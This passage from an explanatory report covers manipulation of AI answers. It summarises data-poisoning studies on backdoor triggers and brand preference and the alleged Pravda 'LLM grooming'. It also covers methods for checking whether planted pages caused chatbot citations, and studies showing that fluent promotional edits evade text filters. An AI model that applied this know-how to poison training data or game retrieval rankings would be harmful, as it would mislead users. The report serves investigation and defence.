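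|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish trigger, up to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | Trigger works | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues, brand preference, 1.3 billion parameters | About 10,400 texts, 520,000 tokens | Up 11.2 points | Up 2.3 points |
| Graf and colleagues, same model, highest dose | About 1 million texts, 52 million tokens | Up 19.0 points | Up 2.6 points |
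| Zhang and colleagues (2024), product preference, up to 7 billion parameters | 100 million tokens | Not measured in the same way | Still measurable |

The figure of 186,000 attempts has the same problem, because it is based on a target of 250 documents, taken from the backdoor study. To get 10,400 comments into the corpus at a rate of 0.13%, a spammer would need to try about 7.7 million pages. The researchers tested no lower dose, so fewer comments might also have had some effect.

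It also isn't clear how to scale these numbers up to a commercial model. If the effect depends on the planted texts' share of the data, 0.001% of a trillion tokens is 10 million tokens, or 200,000 short texts. If it depends on the number of texts, as it did for the backdoor, 10,400 might have a similar effect in a much bigger corpus. The results from Graf and colleagues hint that the number matters more than the share. Before tuning, about 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 moved a model eleven times its size by 11.1 points, despite making up a tenth of the share of its training data. But other combinations match less well, and the researchers didn't set out to test this. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed,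 which is another reason not to trust any single number.

All these experiments also repeat a few messages many times. Graf and colleagues used 40 texts for each promoted company, so at the lowest dose their largest model was trained on each one about 260 times. They added the texts after filtering, so the duplicates were not removed. A real campaign would have to get its message past the filters, perhaps by wording it in thousands of different ways.

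### The Pravda network

The best-known alleged attempt to influence training data involves the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages. Some researchers who track disinformation allege that its operators publish so much in order to get their claims into language models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". The operators own the sites, so this isn't a case of hacking.

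Chatbots have cited Pravda pages and repeated some of the network's claims. Other researchers reply that this happens mainly on obscure questions that few reliable sources cover. A chatbot that searches for an answer to such a question may find a Pravda article and little else, as in the hot-dog test. This can happen without any effect on training, and it explains the citations better, since links normally come from retrieval. Evidence of grooming would require a model to repeat the network's claims with search switched off, and even then the model might have learned them from other Russian media.

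## Checking a suspicious citation

Suppose a reporter asks ChatGPT where to play online slots. It recommends Copper Teapot Casino (an invented name) and cites a casino page on a lunch club's website. She wants to know whether somebody planted the page, and whether ChatGPT took the recommendation from it. She can often answer the first question by inspecting the site and asking its owner. To answer the second, she has to ask ChatGPT the same question many times, and even that may not settle it.

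### Save the answer before asking again

The reporter should first record the exact question, the full answer with its links, the date and time, the product and model, and whether search was on. She should also note her country, her language and whether she was logged in, because some chatbots adapt their answers to an account's history.

A likely mistake is to repeat the query before saving the original answer and its links, because both may change. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports a test of 2,961 prompt runs in which ChatGPT and Google's AI search had less than a 1 in 100 chance of giving the same list of brands twice. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that the cited websites also changed when the same query was repeated. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of websites, the overlap was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.4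 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity.

She also has to choose between the ChatGPT app and OpenAI's programming interface, the API. The app shows what the public sees, but the API keeps a better record. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, the API's log lists separately the searches, the pages the model opened and the addresses it cited. The log usually includes the search queries.

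The API is no more stable than the app and is not a substitute for it. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) ran six questions about business software six times each. The top recommendation changed on four questions in the app and four in the API, but they were not the same four.

She should save the casino page the same day, because the site's owner may find and delete it. *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (2024) cites earlier research in which site owners took a median of about 15 days to clean up injected pages. She needs the page's source code as well as a screenshot, because a screenshot misses white text on a white background. Ideally, she should also save a copy in the Internet Archive so that other people can check it.

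### Inspect the page and the site around it

The quickest check is whether the page fits the site. A casino ranking is out of place on a lunch club's website, and *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) mentions researchers who used this kind of mismatch to build a detector of injected pages. But a mismatch doesn't prove that the site was hacked, because the new owner of an expired domain, or a charity that needs the money, can publish an equally odd page. A page that seems out of place may also turn out to fit, since a charity that helps people with gambling problems has good reasons to write about casinos.

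Next, she can try to reach the page from the homepage using the menus, the list of recent posts and the site's search. If she can't, the owner may not know the page exists. Sites that haven't been hacked also have unlinked pages, such as sign-up forms for past events, so this is only a reason to keep looking.

She can then check whether the site has other pages like this one. Typing "site:" and the site's address into Google limits the results to that site, and adding "casino" narrows them further. Google's guide for site owners, *How do I know if my site was hacked?*, recommends the search without the keyword for finding pages that a hacker may have added. *Just Dork and Crawl* (2025) combined keyword searches with a crawler to find gambling content on hacked Indonesian websites, where the intruders often used redirects and hidden addresses instead of changing anything visible.

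Fifty casino pages in one week on a site that normally publishes once a month would suggest that software posted them. The dates printed on the pages are unreliable, since whoever writes a page can choose its date. A Google search of the site that finds no such pages doesn't clear it, because Google can only list pages it has indexed.

To look for hidden text, she can select everything on the page, which usually makes white text visible, and then read the source code. Ordinary sites also hide text, such as folded menus and descriptions for blind visitors, so she has to check what the hidden text is about. She should also copy the address of each outbound link without clicking it. Links to casinos often contain a code identifying the affiliate who earns a commission on new players. If the only link leads somewhere unrelated to the recommended casinos, the ranking may be filler, as it probably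 was on the youth coalition's site that Digitaloft found.

Finally, the reporter can check whether the site sends crawlers a different page from the one human visitors see. She can set her browser to identify itself as Googlebot and reload the page. If casino text appears only then, the site is cloaking, and a hack becomes much more likely. If nothing changes, the site may still be cloaking by IP address.

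web.dev's *Fix the cloaked keywords and links hack* warns that a hacked page may tell human visitors that it doesn't exist while still showing spam to Google, so an error message doesn't prove that the spam is gone. The site's owner can check with the URL Inspection tool in Google's Search Console, which shows the page as Google receives it. This would probably have worked even on a site where Sucuri found a script that checked IP addresses, because the script was written to show the spam to Google's inspection tools as well.

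Some spam requires no change to the website. Many sites display whatever words are in the web address, for instance on a search page that reads "No results for" followed by the visitor's query. *Seeing the Unseen* describes spammers who use such features to get promotional text into search engines under a respected site's name. If the advertisement is in the address itself, often after a question mark, the spammer probably didn't need to hack anything.

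### Check the site's history, then ask the owner

The Internet Archive can show whether the same organisation has run the site throughout. If the archived pages show the lunch club's menus every year up to last month, an intruder or a paid placement is more likely than a new owner. If they show menus until 2019, then nothing, then casino pages, someone probably bought an expired domain. Some buyers restore the old pages to make a site look unchanged, so she should also look elsewhere for recent evidence that the club is active, such as its entry in a charity register.

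Registration records give the domain's registration date. A recent date on a site that claims to be 15 years old suggests that the old registration lapsed. An old date proves less, because a buyer who takes over a domain before its registration ends completely can keep the original date. Without this history, a strange casino page on an expired domain is easy to mistake for a hack. Four of the seven pages in the Digitaloft report were on expired domains.

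Then she should ask the owner, using a phone number or address she found somewhere other than the suspicious site. If the domain expired and someone else bought it, a message sent through the site would go to the new owner. It's better to ask whether the club, or anyone acting for it, published the page or accepted money for it than to ask whether the site was hacked, because an owner who sold the page could just say yes to that.

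A site owner who denies publishing the page can look for signs of a hack that an outsider can't see. web.dev's *FAQ for hacked sites* lists new accounts with administrator privileges among these signs, and the Security Issues section of Search Console shows examples of hacked pages that Google has detected. If the owner finds an unknown account created the day before the casino page, that is very strong evidence of a hack. If the owner doesn't reply, the person checking the citation can only say that the page looks planted.

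| Check | Page on a hacked site | Repurposed expired domain | Paid placement | Genuine page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the site | Active and about something else | Old content gone, or restored and never updated | Active, perhaps with other advertising articles | Active, often with related articles |
| Site's own menus | Usually no link to the page | Often link to it, since casinos are now the main subject | May list it under "partners" or "sponsored" | Usually link to it |
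| Archived copies | Same organisation throughout | A gap or a sudden change of subject | Same organisation throughout | Same organisation, often with earlier pages like it |
| Registration | No break | Often a recent date | No break | No break |
| Crawler's view | May differ from the visitor's | Usually the same | Usually the same | The same |
| Best confirmation | The owner denies publishing it and finds the intruder's account or files | The former owner says it gave up the address | An invoice, or the owner's admission | The owner names the author and explains why they wrote it |

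A hijacked subdomain looks much like the first column, but the organisation's IT staff can recognise one by checking where the subdomain points.

### Test whether the answer used the page

Even if the lunch club confirms the hack, ChatGPT may have got Copper Teapot's name from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the cited page supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the page also helped cause the statement. A model that already has an answer can write it and then link to any page that seems to support it.

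Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of its answer into a plot summary of a Batman TV episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

This happened with 9% to 15% of the statements they tested on questions based on Wikipedia, but with only 3% on questions based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had found a rate of 57% with an older and much larger model. That figure comes from passages the researchers had doctored, and only from answers in which the model repeated its earlier statement. Neither study measured how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, though people often quote the 57% as if it did, and the summary of Wallat's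 paper suggests this reading.

The reporter can learn more by repeating the question. She should count how many answers recommend Copper Teapot at all, rather than how many list it first, because the first item often changes between answers. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. Eight runs almost always identified the most frequent first item when it had a clear lead, but only about half the time when two items were close.

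She also needs enough runs. If ChatGPT cites the page in one answer out of 20, she has about a two-thirds chance of missing it in eight runs and about a 13% chance in 40. Each run should start a new chat, because in an old one the model can read its earlier answer. She should leave the answer that first made her suspicious out of the count, since she is only investigating this page because of it.

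Suppose she runs the question 40 times with search on and 40 times with search off, and gets these invented results:

| Runs | Number | Recommended Copper Teapot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on, lunch club's page cited | 14 | 13 | 93% |
| Search on, page not cited | 26 | 2 | 8% |
| Search off | 40 | 0 | 0% |

With search off, ChatGPT named the casino in none of 40 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7.5%. That upper bound comes from a common rule of thumb for zero results, which divides 3 by the number of runs. If the true rate were 7.5%, all 40 runs would miss the casino only about 4% of the time. With search on, ChatGPT recommended it in 15 of 40 runs (37.5%), so the name probably came through retrieval.

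This bound assumes that the model recommended some casino in every run without search. If it refused to name any in 30 of those runs, only ten runs count, and the upper bound rises to about 26%. She should also check that the model didn't search. In the API, she can leave out the search tool, which is more reliable than asking the model not to use it.

The difference between 93% and 8% is also unlikely to be due to chance. With so few runs, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 99% when ChatGPT cites the page and from 2% to 24% when it doesn't, but those ranges are still far apart.

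### Why this doesn't prove that the page caused the recommendation

ChatGPT may cite the page and name the casino in the same answers because both depend on what it searched for. Perhaps it searched for "casinos with fast payouts" in 14 runs and for "best online slots" in the other 26. The first search might return the lunch club's page along with five ordinary review sites that also recommend Copper Teapot. ChatGPT would then name the casino whenever it cited the page, even if it took the name from the review sites.

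There is good evidence that searches have this kind of effect. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) repeatedly asked three AI systems 80 shopping questions. When two answers to the same question came from more similar searches, they shared more sources and more brands. In GPT-5.5's answers, the overlap in brands rose almost as steeply as the overlap in sources.

The researchers also found that when GPT-5.5 mentioned a brand, at least one of the sources it returned named that brand 95.5% of the time, though matches were much less common in Chen and Koudas's test. So finding Copper Teapot on a cited page is weak evidence that the page led the model to mention it, because other sources for the same answer may name it too. The reporter should read all the sources and, if the log includes the search query, compare only runs that used the same one.

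The model's memory could also affect how it ranks pages. In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues gave models five product pages to rank and changed the names on one of them. The page ranked 0.44 places higher on average with its real brand and product names than with invented ones. A model may therefore favour a casino it recognises on a page, even if it never names that casino without searching.

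The other 26 runs aren't a perfect comparison either, because ChatGPT also reads pages it doesn't cite. The two recommendations in those runs could have come from the lunch club's page too.

Her findings apply only to the engine she tested. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every answer, while Perplexity never listed it.

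### Run the question again without the page

A stronger test is to remove the page and keep everything else the same. The reporter, or more realistically a researcher helping her, can save all the pages from one of the 14 runs and switch off live search. She can then give a model the question and the saved pages, 40 times with the lunch club's page and 40 times without it. If recommendations of Copper Teapot fall from 36 to 4 without the page, it caused most of them in this setup. If they fall only from 36 to 34, the other pages were enough to produce most of the recommendations.

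Removing a page also makes the material shorter, which could change the answer by itself. The researcher should therefore run a third version that replaces the planted ranking with a casino ranking of the same length that doesn't mention Copper Teapot. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) used a similar control. Deleting the correct answer from a text lowered models' scores by 37 to 65 points, while deleting other words of the same length lowered them by at most 13.

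The runs with the original pages are essential too, as one of Khan and Bhuyan's results shows. In one version of their test, they added words to passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited the original passages every time and the doctored ones 79% to 90% of the time. Without the runs on the originals, the second figure would look like proof that the added words attracted citations.

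An even more convincing version of the test is to replace the casino's name on the lunch club's page with another invented name. If the model then recommends the new name, the name must have come from that page.

If several planted pages recommend the same casino, removing one might change nothing. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed sources from questions that needed two pieces of evidence and found that removing both did far more damage than removing either one. The researcher should therefore also remove all the suspicious pages together before concluding that they had no effect.

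Reading the pages and judging which one looks most useful cannot replace this test. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed documents one at a time from what a search agent had read, then let the agent continue from that point. Across 23,322 observations, a standard measure of a document's usefulness had almost no correlation with the effect of removing it (−0.026). The agent was answering factual questions that took several searches, so the mismatch may be smaller for a simple request for a casino recommendation.

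The controlled test shows only what a model does with a fixed set of pages. The real ChatGPT would search again and might find another page that recommends Copper Teapot. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) proposes saving every stage, from the request to the final answer, and then changing one stage at a time to show where a page has its effect, but an outsider can't save every stage of ChatGPT's search.

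The nearest alternative is to block the lunch club's domain in the API's search filters and run the live search again. She would have to check the list of sources each time. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that blocked domains still appeared in 13 of 213 tests.

### How many flagged pages are really planted

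Someone checking many citations will probably use a detector, a program that flags pages that look planted. Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the pages it flags, because planted pages are rare.

Suppose that AI systems cite one million pages, of which 0.3% are planted. The detector catches 90% of the planted pages and wrongly flags 2% of the others. (All these figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.)

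| | Pages | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| Not planted | 997,000 | 19,940 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 22,640 |

Only 2,700 of the 22,640 flagged pages, or about 12%, are planted. Publishing the whole list as "hacked websites" would wrongly accuse the owners of nearly 20,000 pages. The detector catches 90% of planted pages, which is easy to misread as "90% of flagged pages are planted".

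The result depends heavily on which pages the detector checks. Among 1,000 casino rankings on unrelated websites, perhaps 300 are planted. With the same error rates, the detector would flag 270 of those and 14 others, so 95% of its warnings would be correct. But the error rates would probably change, because the other 700 pages would include many expired domains and paid placements, which look much like hacked sites. If the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the 700, only 56% of its warnings would be correct.

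A flag alone therefore justifies starting the inspection described above, but not publishing an accusation. Even when the detector is right, the site's owner is a victim. Privately telling the lunch club that its website has a casino page is more useful than naming the club on a public list, and it does little harm if the detector was wrong.

### Who ordered the page

Accusing Copper Teapot is riskier still, because an agency may have bought the placement without the casino's knowledge. An affiliate may also have planted the page to earn commissions. *Seeing the Unseen* describes the same motive for search spam on cloud platforms. In that case, the casino would have paid for new players without asking for a page on a charity's website.

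The spammer may also have added Copper Teapot to make the list look believable, since a ranking that contains only one unknown casino would be suspicious. In that case the real customer might be lower on the list or own a site the page links to. A rival could also plant a page to get Copper Teapot into trouble, though there's no sign that this is common.

An affiliate code in a link is a better clue than first place in the ranking, because it identifies an account that can receive money. Usually only the affiliate programme can identify the account's owner, who may have hired someone else to place the link. The reporter should ask the casino whether it recognises the code and whether it paid anyone for promotion in the weeks when the page appeared.

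If the club confirms the hack and the casino doesn't reply, she can report that ChatGPT cited a page recommending Copper Teapot and that the lunch club says it didn't publish the page. She could add that the casino's name appeared mostly in answers that cited the page. To accuse Copper Teapot of hacking a charity to influence ChatGPT, she would also need evidence of who ordered the page and why.

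## Finding related pages and filtering them at scale

Once the lunch club confirms that it didn't publish the casino page, the reporter can use that page to look for others. The wording may differ on every hacked site, but the links still have to lead to whoever profits, and the publishing software often leaves the same traces.

| What two pages share | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
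| Affiliate code or obscure link target | Who earns money from the pages | Honest review sites may link to the same casino |
| Phone number or chat account | Who answers the calls or messages | A spammer may have copied a real company's number |
| Title or page template | The software or writer behind the pages | Several groups may use the same template |
| Byline | The system that generated the articles, as with "Ashley" on the hijacked subdomains | Common names match by chance |
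| Folder or file name | The tool that planted the pages | One developer may sell the tool to several groups |
| Publication time | A single automated job | The dates on the pages may be false |

### Why rare matches count for more

Suppose the reporter finds casino pages on the websites of the lunch club, a driving school, a village choir, a dentist and a beekeepers' association. All five pages link to the same obscure address, and each is in a folder oddly named "rv-guide-77". Three of the sites also use the same free WordPress theme, a ready-made design.

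If 1 in 20 websites uses that theme, she would expect to see it on 50,000 of a million unrelated sites. If 1 in 10,000 has the link and 1 in 10,000 has the folder, she would expect each of them on about 100 sites, but both together on only 0.01. Four more sites with both are therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. (All these rates are invented.)

That calculation assumes the link and the folder are independent. If a developer sells a toolkit that creates the folder and inserts the link by default, the two matches count as only one piece of evidence, and different customers may have hacked the five sites. She can check this by searching for the folder name on its own. If the folder also appears with other links, it probably identifies the toolkit, and the link is a better clue to the customer.

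The theme is even weaker evidence than "1 in 20" suggests. The lunch club's volunteer chose it years before the break-in, so hacked sites should use it about as often as other sites do. A security hole in the theme would make it more common among hacked sites, but several unrelated intruders could have used the same hole.

The same problem affects the method in *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (2022), which connects websites that share Google advertising or analytics IDs. An ID in the lunch club's normal page design belongs to the club, so it would lead the reporter to the club's other websites. She could trace the intruder only through an ID inside the planted content.

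### Groups that merge by mistake

Frieß and colleagues grouped their hijacked subdomains by collecting phone numbers, chat accounts, shortened links and IP addresses from the pages and connecting any two that appeared on the same page. The largest group covered 743 hijacked domains, all promoting Indonesian gambling, and the next largest covered 414. Most of the 1,798 groups contained only one or two identifiers, so the method left many pages unconnected. About 22% of the pages they collected, some 12,000, were WordPress homepages, so grouping pages by their use of WordPress would have meant very little.

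The opposite error is to join unrelated groups. Shimamura, Matsugaya and colleagues (2025) studied 692,865 fake shops that hacked websites had sent visitors to in *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors*. They connected shops that shared an email address, a server for counting visitors, or an account number with a Chinese visitor-counting service. One shared email address could join two large groups that had no other connection, so the researchers removed the email addresses and account numbers one at a time and checked whether a group split. The group with the most domains split into 28 smaller groups.

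They ended up with 17 groups large enough to study, but nobody has confirmed that each one is a separate gang. They left the hacked sites out of the grouping because many led to only one to three shop domains. The reporter may have the same difficulty if each hacked site has a single casino page with one link.

Sites with similar page designs may not share an owner. *Movie Pirates of the Caribbean* (2018) compared illegal streaming sites and found 28 pairs that were more than 75% similar. Registration records confirmed a common owner for some of the sites, but the researchers couldn't prove it for others, and some of the similarity came from shared templates.

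### How GEOHunter found its accounts

Tang and colleagues used their tool GEOHunter to map the Chinese network of paid articles. The articles were user posts on the platforms Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai, not pages on hacked sites.

The researchers had bought articles for a fictitious company, and they started with the two accounts that published them. They used a language model to identify possible clients from the titles of the accounts' other articles. They kept names that were specific, promoted in the article and rare in ordinary writing, then searched the platforms for other accounts that used those names in titles.

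They accepted an account into the network if it had posted since the start of 2025 and met at least one of these conditions:

- It promoted at least two clients.
- Its title for a client was identical or very similar to another account's title for the same client.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The researchers took more client names from the accepted accounts and repeated the process until their searches found few new accounts, which gave them 3,755 in total. They collected articles from 2,016 of those and set aside 31 that were genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985.

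The figure of 466,357 promotional articles is mostly inferred, because only 11% of them named a known client in the title. The researchers identified the others from typical wording in the title, with a text classifier, or from other posts by the same account. A human checker agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153 articles.

The rule for accepting accounts is also less well tested than its reported precision suggests. That precision, the share of accepted accounts that belonged to the network, is 92.3%. A human had labelled 65 of the 72 test accounts as part of the network and 7 as independent. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 and 5 of the 7. Accepting all 72 would have given a precision of 90.3%, so the test barely shows whether the rule can recognise an independent account. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to establish this.

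The timing of the articles is more convincing evidence that they were not written independently. Titles from Bilibili reappeared on Baijiahao 1,394 times, and 49% of those copies appeared within an hour. One Baijiahao account had 17 articles, and 16 of them shared titles with articles from the original Bilibili account, with a median gap of half a minute.

### Why the network's share ranges from 4.5% to 20%

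To measure how often AI systems cited the network, Tang and colleagues asked nine of them for recommendations in nine product and service categories. They could still open 1,580 of the pages cited in the answers. They then applied three definitions of a network page, each including everything in the one above it:

| Definition | What it adds | All nine systems | Baidu's Wenxin | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
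| Strict | Pages written by a known network account | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Extended | Pages elsewhere whose title matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Broad | Any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The strict definition undercounts because it covers only three platforms and the network's articles also appear on other sites, while the broad definition overcounts because it includes genuine reviews and news. All of ChatGPT's 16% comes from pages whose only known connection to the network is that they name a client. For these questions, 7.2% is probably closer to the truth, and it is a misreading to say that 20% of AI citations come from a paid network. Even the 7.2% includes some genuine news reports, and removing the known errors lowers it to 5.8%.

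The researchers also chose categories in which the network's clients were paying for promotion. The percentages therefore don't describe AI answers in general.

### Which of these signals would work on hacked sites

Some of GEOHunter's signals have close equivalents on hacked websites, but others would be misleading there.

| Signal on the Chinese platforms | Equivalent on hacked sites |
|---|---|
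| Several accounts use the same title for one client | Unrelated websites have the same title or template for one casino |
| Several accounts post about a client within a day | Crawlers first find pages about one casino on unrelated websites at about the same time |
| One account promotes several unrelated clients | Weak, because any casino ranking names several companies |
| Accounts have almost no readers (a median of 9 followers on Bilibili) | None, because a hacked charity may have many real visitors |
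| Most accounts published advertising from the start | The reverse: years of ordinary pages, then a sudden change |

The last row matters most. On Bilibili, 68% of the main network accounts published a promotional article as their first post, whereas the lunch club's website had published menus for years before a casino ranking appeared on it. A filter that favours publishers with a long, honest history would help against new spam accounts, but it would also favour a hacked site. To catch hacked sites, a filter has to look for a break in that history.

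Publication times would also be harder to use, because the dates on planted pages are unreliable. The date a crawler first fetched the page is safer, although it may be weeks late.

The wording of planted pages can change quickly. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, ranking titles made up 50% of promotional articles in December 2025 but 18% in September 2026, six months after the consumer-rights broadcast. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was avoiding detection or its clients wanted something different. A filter that looked only for "top 10" titles would have missed a growing share of the network's articles.

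### What text filters catch

A text filter examines the wording of a page without checking who published it. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 15 methods of editing text raised an item in a model's ranking, and how easily filters detected the edits. The study used 729 items, mostly products, in lists of 7 to 10. In each test, a language model ranked the whole list before and after one item's description was changed.

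They measured the rank gain as

(old rank − new rank) / (number of items − 1)

If an item in a list of ten moves from seventh to fourth place, its gain is 3/9, or about 0.33. The averages are much smaller because many edits had no effect.

The researchers then used a second language model to judge whether each description was meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set the model's threshold so that it flagged 6% of the unedited descriptions.

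| Edit | Average rank gain | Edits flagged | Gain left after removing flagged edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding quotes | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 |
| Adding statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 |
| General improvement in several styles | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 |
| Repeated attempts, with feedback from the ranking model | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 |
| Garbled text designed to steer the model (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 |

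The judge caught all the garbled text, which hardly worked, and missed most of the edits that worked best. (The repeated-attempts row is for text written by the model Qwen; the judge flagged 60% when a Llama model wrote it.) Removing the flagged edits left almost all of the gain from an authoritative tone. A salesperson and an expert can write the same confident sentence, so the judge would have to flag many honest descriptions to catch more of these edits.

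The researchers also tried a list of promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice", which caught 74% of the general improvements but only 19% of the edits that added statistics. Such a list would be nearly useless for casino rankings, because honest rankings also have "best" in their titles.

### Why perplexity misses fluent promotion

Many filters use *perplexity*, a measure of how predictable text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave the i-th token a probability of pᵢ, it is

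perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If the model gives every token in a text a 1 in 20 chance, the text's perplexity is 20. Garbled text has a high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict.

Fluent advertising, such as "A trusted choice for players who want fast payouts", is easy for a language model to predict. Nimase and colleagues divided the perplexity of each edited description by that of the original. The ratio was between 1.56 and 8.97 for garbled text, but 0.86 for an authoritative tone and 0.43 for general improvement. The promotional versions were more predictable than the originals, so a filter that looks for strange text would let them through. Flagging very predictable text instead would probably catch a lot of dull but honest writing.

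A threshold that works on one set of pages may also fail on another. When the researchers set the judge's threshold to flag 5% of honest descriptions in four datasets, the judge flagged 43% of those in the fifth. That dataset had only 30 items, but the result is a good reason not to apply a threshold set on shopping pages to charity websites.

### A filter that looks for persuasion

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores a text for five persuasion techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. Two simpler checks look for garbled text and exaggerated relevance. The system moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason.

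The researchers tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 promotional texts, each written to promote one item among about ten. Half presented a chain of reasoning that ended in the promoted item, and half imitated a customer review. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It also blocked 449 of the 467 promotional texts that had pushed an item into the top three.

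The results are impressive, but the test conditions were favourable. The same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the promotional texts, ranked the items and acted as the judge, and a model may recognise its own style more easily. Using GPT-4o as the judge gave similar results, but it belongs to the same model family. The promotional texts were also much longer than the honest ones, so a filter that checked only length did nearly as well. When the researchers shortened the promotional texts, most stopped working, but most of the few that still worked got past SCI-Defense at its normal threshold.

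Most of the texts were also about Amazon products. On general web pages, which are closer to a planted listicle, SCI-Defense caught only 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews. An independent test would be valuable because the paper lists TopCited.ai, which already uses the system, among the authors' affiliations.

The researchers then tried other kinds of promotion without changing any thresholds:

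| New type of promotion | Caught |
|---|---|
| Invented endorsements from authorities | 100% |
| Invented popularity | 100% |
| Added quotations | 70% |
| Released StealthRank prompts | 22% |
| Added citations | 13% |
| Added statistics | 3% |
| Authoritative tone | 2% |
| A long list of possible uses and users | 1% |

The judge in *GEO-BENCH* caught 74% of the edits that added invented statistics, but SCI-Defense caught 3%. The two papers used different datasets, thresholds and instructions. Nimase and colleagues asked whether the text was meant to influence a ranking, while Yu and colleagues asked about specific persuasion techniques, none of which an invented number strongly matches. A claim that AI can detect manipulated text therefore means little without the judge's instructions.

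Neither paper tested rankings of competing brands. SCI-Defense might flag an honest comparison of vacuum cleaners, because it also criticises named rivals and ends with a verdict. Even a perfect detector of persuasion wouldn't show whether the lunch club had agreed to publish its casino page.

### Which signals to combine

The evidence best supports using text to choose which pages to inspect, shared features to find related pages, and site history to work out what happened to each site.

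For the first step, a mismatch between a page and the rest of its site is a more useful signal than a persuasive tone. Looking for this mismatch has already worked on hacked websites, whereas the researchers tested the persuasion filters only on product descriptions and ordinary web passages. Blocklists are a poor substitute, since only 135 of the more than 20,000 hijacked domains that Frieß and colleagues checked had a warning from even one security company.

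For the second step, the reporter should look for at least two rare features inside the planted content, and check that the pages still group together when she ignores any one of them. A shared affiliate code and an identical odd sentence would be good evidence, unlike a shared theme and similar publication dates.

She still has to check each site's history separately, because one campaign may use several kinds of site. Link marketplaces have sold space on both hacked sites and expired domains, so the same affiliate code could appear on the lunch club's site, a defunct charity's expired domain and a blog that accepted payment. The code would connect all three to one advertiser, but only the lunch club's site would have been hacked.

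Nobody appears to have tested this combination on compromised sites with AI-cited listicles, so its error rate is unknown. Even a 1.2% false-positive rate would produce about 12,000 wrong flags in the earlier example of a million citations. The text-filter studies also didn't test cloaked pages. *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* describes an older method that might help with cloaked pages, because it identifies infected pages from patterns in their web addresses without opening them.

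There should be enough hacked sites for a proper test. *Just Dork and Crawl* cites preliminary observations of more than 2,500 Indonesian websites compromised within four months to promote illegal gambling. Researchers could ask the owners of a sample of these sites to confirm the hack, add expired domains, paid placements and legitimate gambling pages for comparison, and measure how often each signal distinguishes the hacked sites from the rest. They should put all pages from one campaign in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a detector could score well just by recognizing one group's template.

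## Removing planted pages and limiting their effect

The lunch club can delete its casino page, but it can't delete the copy in Google's index or the one a model developer has already downloaded. Removing a planted page completely therefore takes work by the site's owner, search and answer engine companies, and model developers.

### What the site's owner should do

Deleting the visible page first is often a mistake. The toolkit that Monarx analysed checks every hour for its hidden administrator account and recreates it if it is missing. It also restores its missing files and empties the logs of common security plugins, which might have shown when the intruder got in. On the site where Sucuri found fake folders, the casino page was a file outside the WordPress database, so WordPress had no casino post to delete.

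The club's volunteer should work in this order, with help from the company that hosts the site:

1. **Save the evidence.** Copy the files, the database and any server logs, and label the copy "infected", as web.dev's *Clean and maintain your site* recommends. If the intruder may have taken personal data, check the club's legal duties before deleting anything.
2. **Take the site offline.** web.dev's *Quarantine your site* suggests showing a static page with the code 503, which means "temporarily unavailable". The intruder then has less opportunity to interfere with the repair.
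3. **Close the entry point.** Update or remove the software that let the intruder in, and change every password. Change them all again at the end, because an intruder who still had access could have seen the new ones.
4. **Remove hidden accounts and files.** Look for accounts in the database itself, because malware can hide them from the WordPress user list. A backup from before the hack is the easiest way to get clean files. Without one, install the software from scratch, since an upgrade can leave infected files behind.
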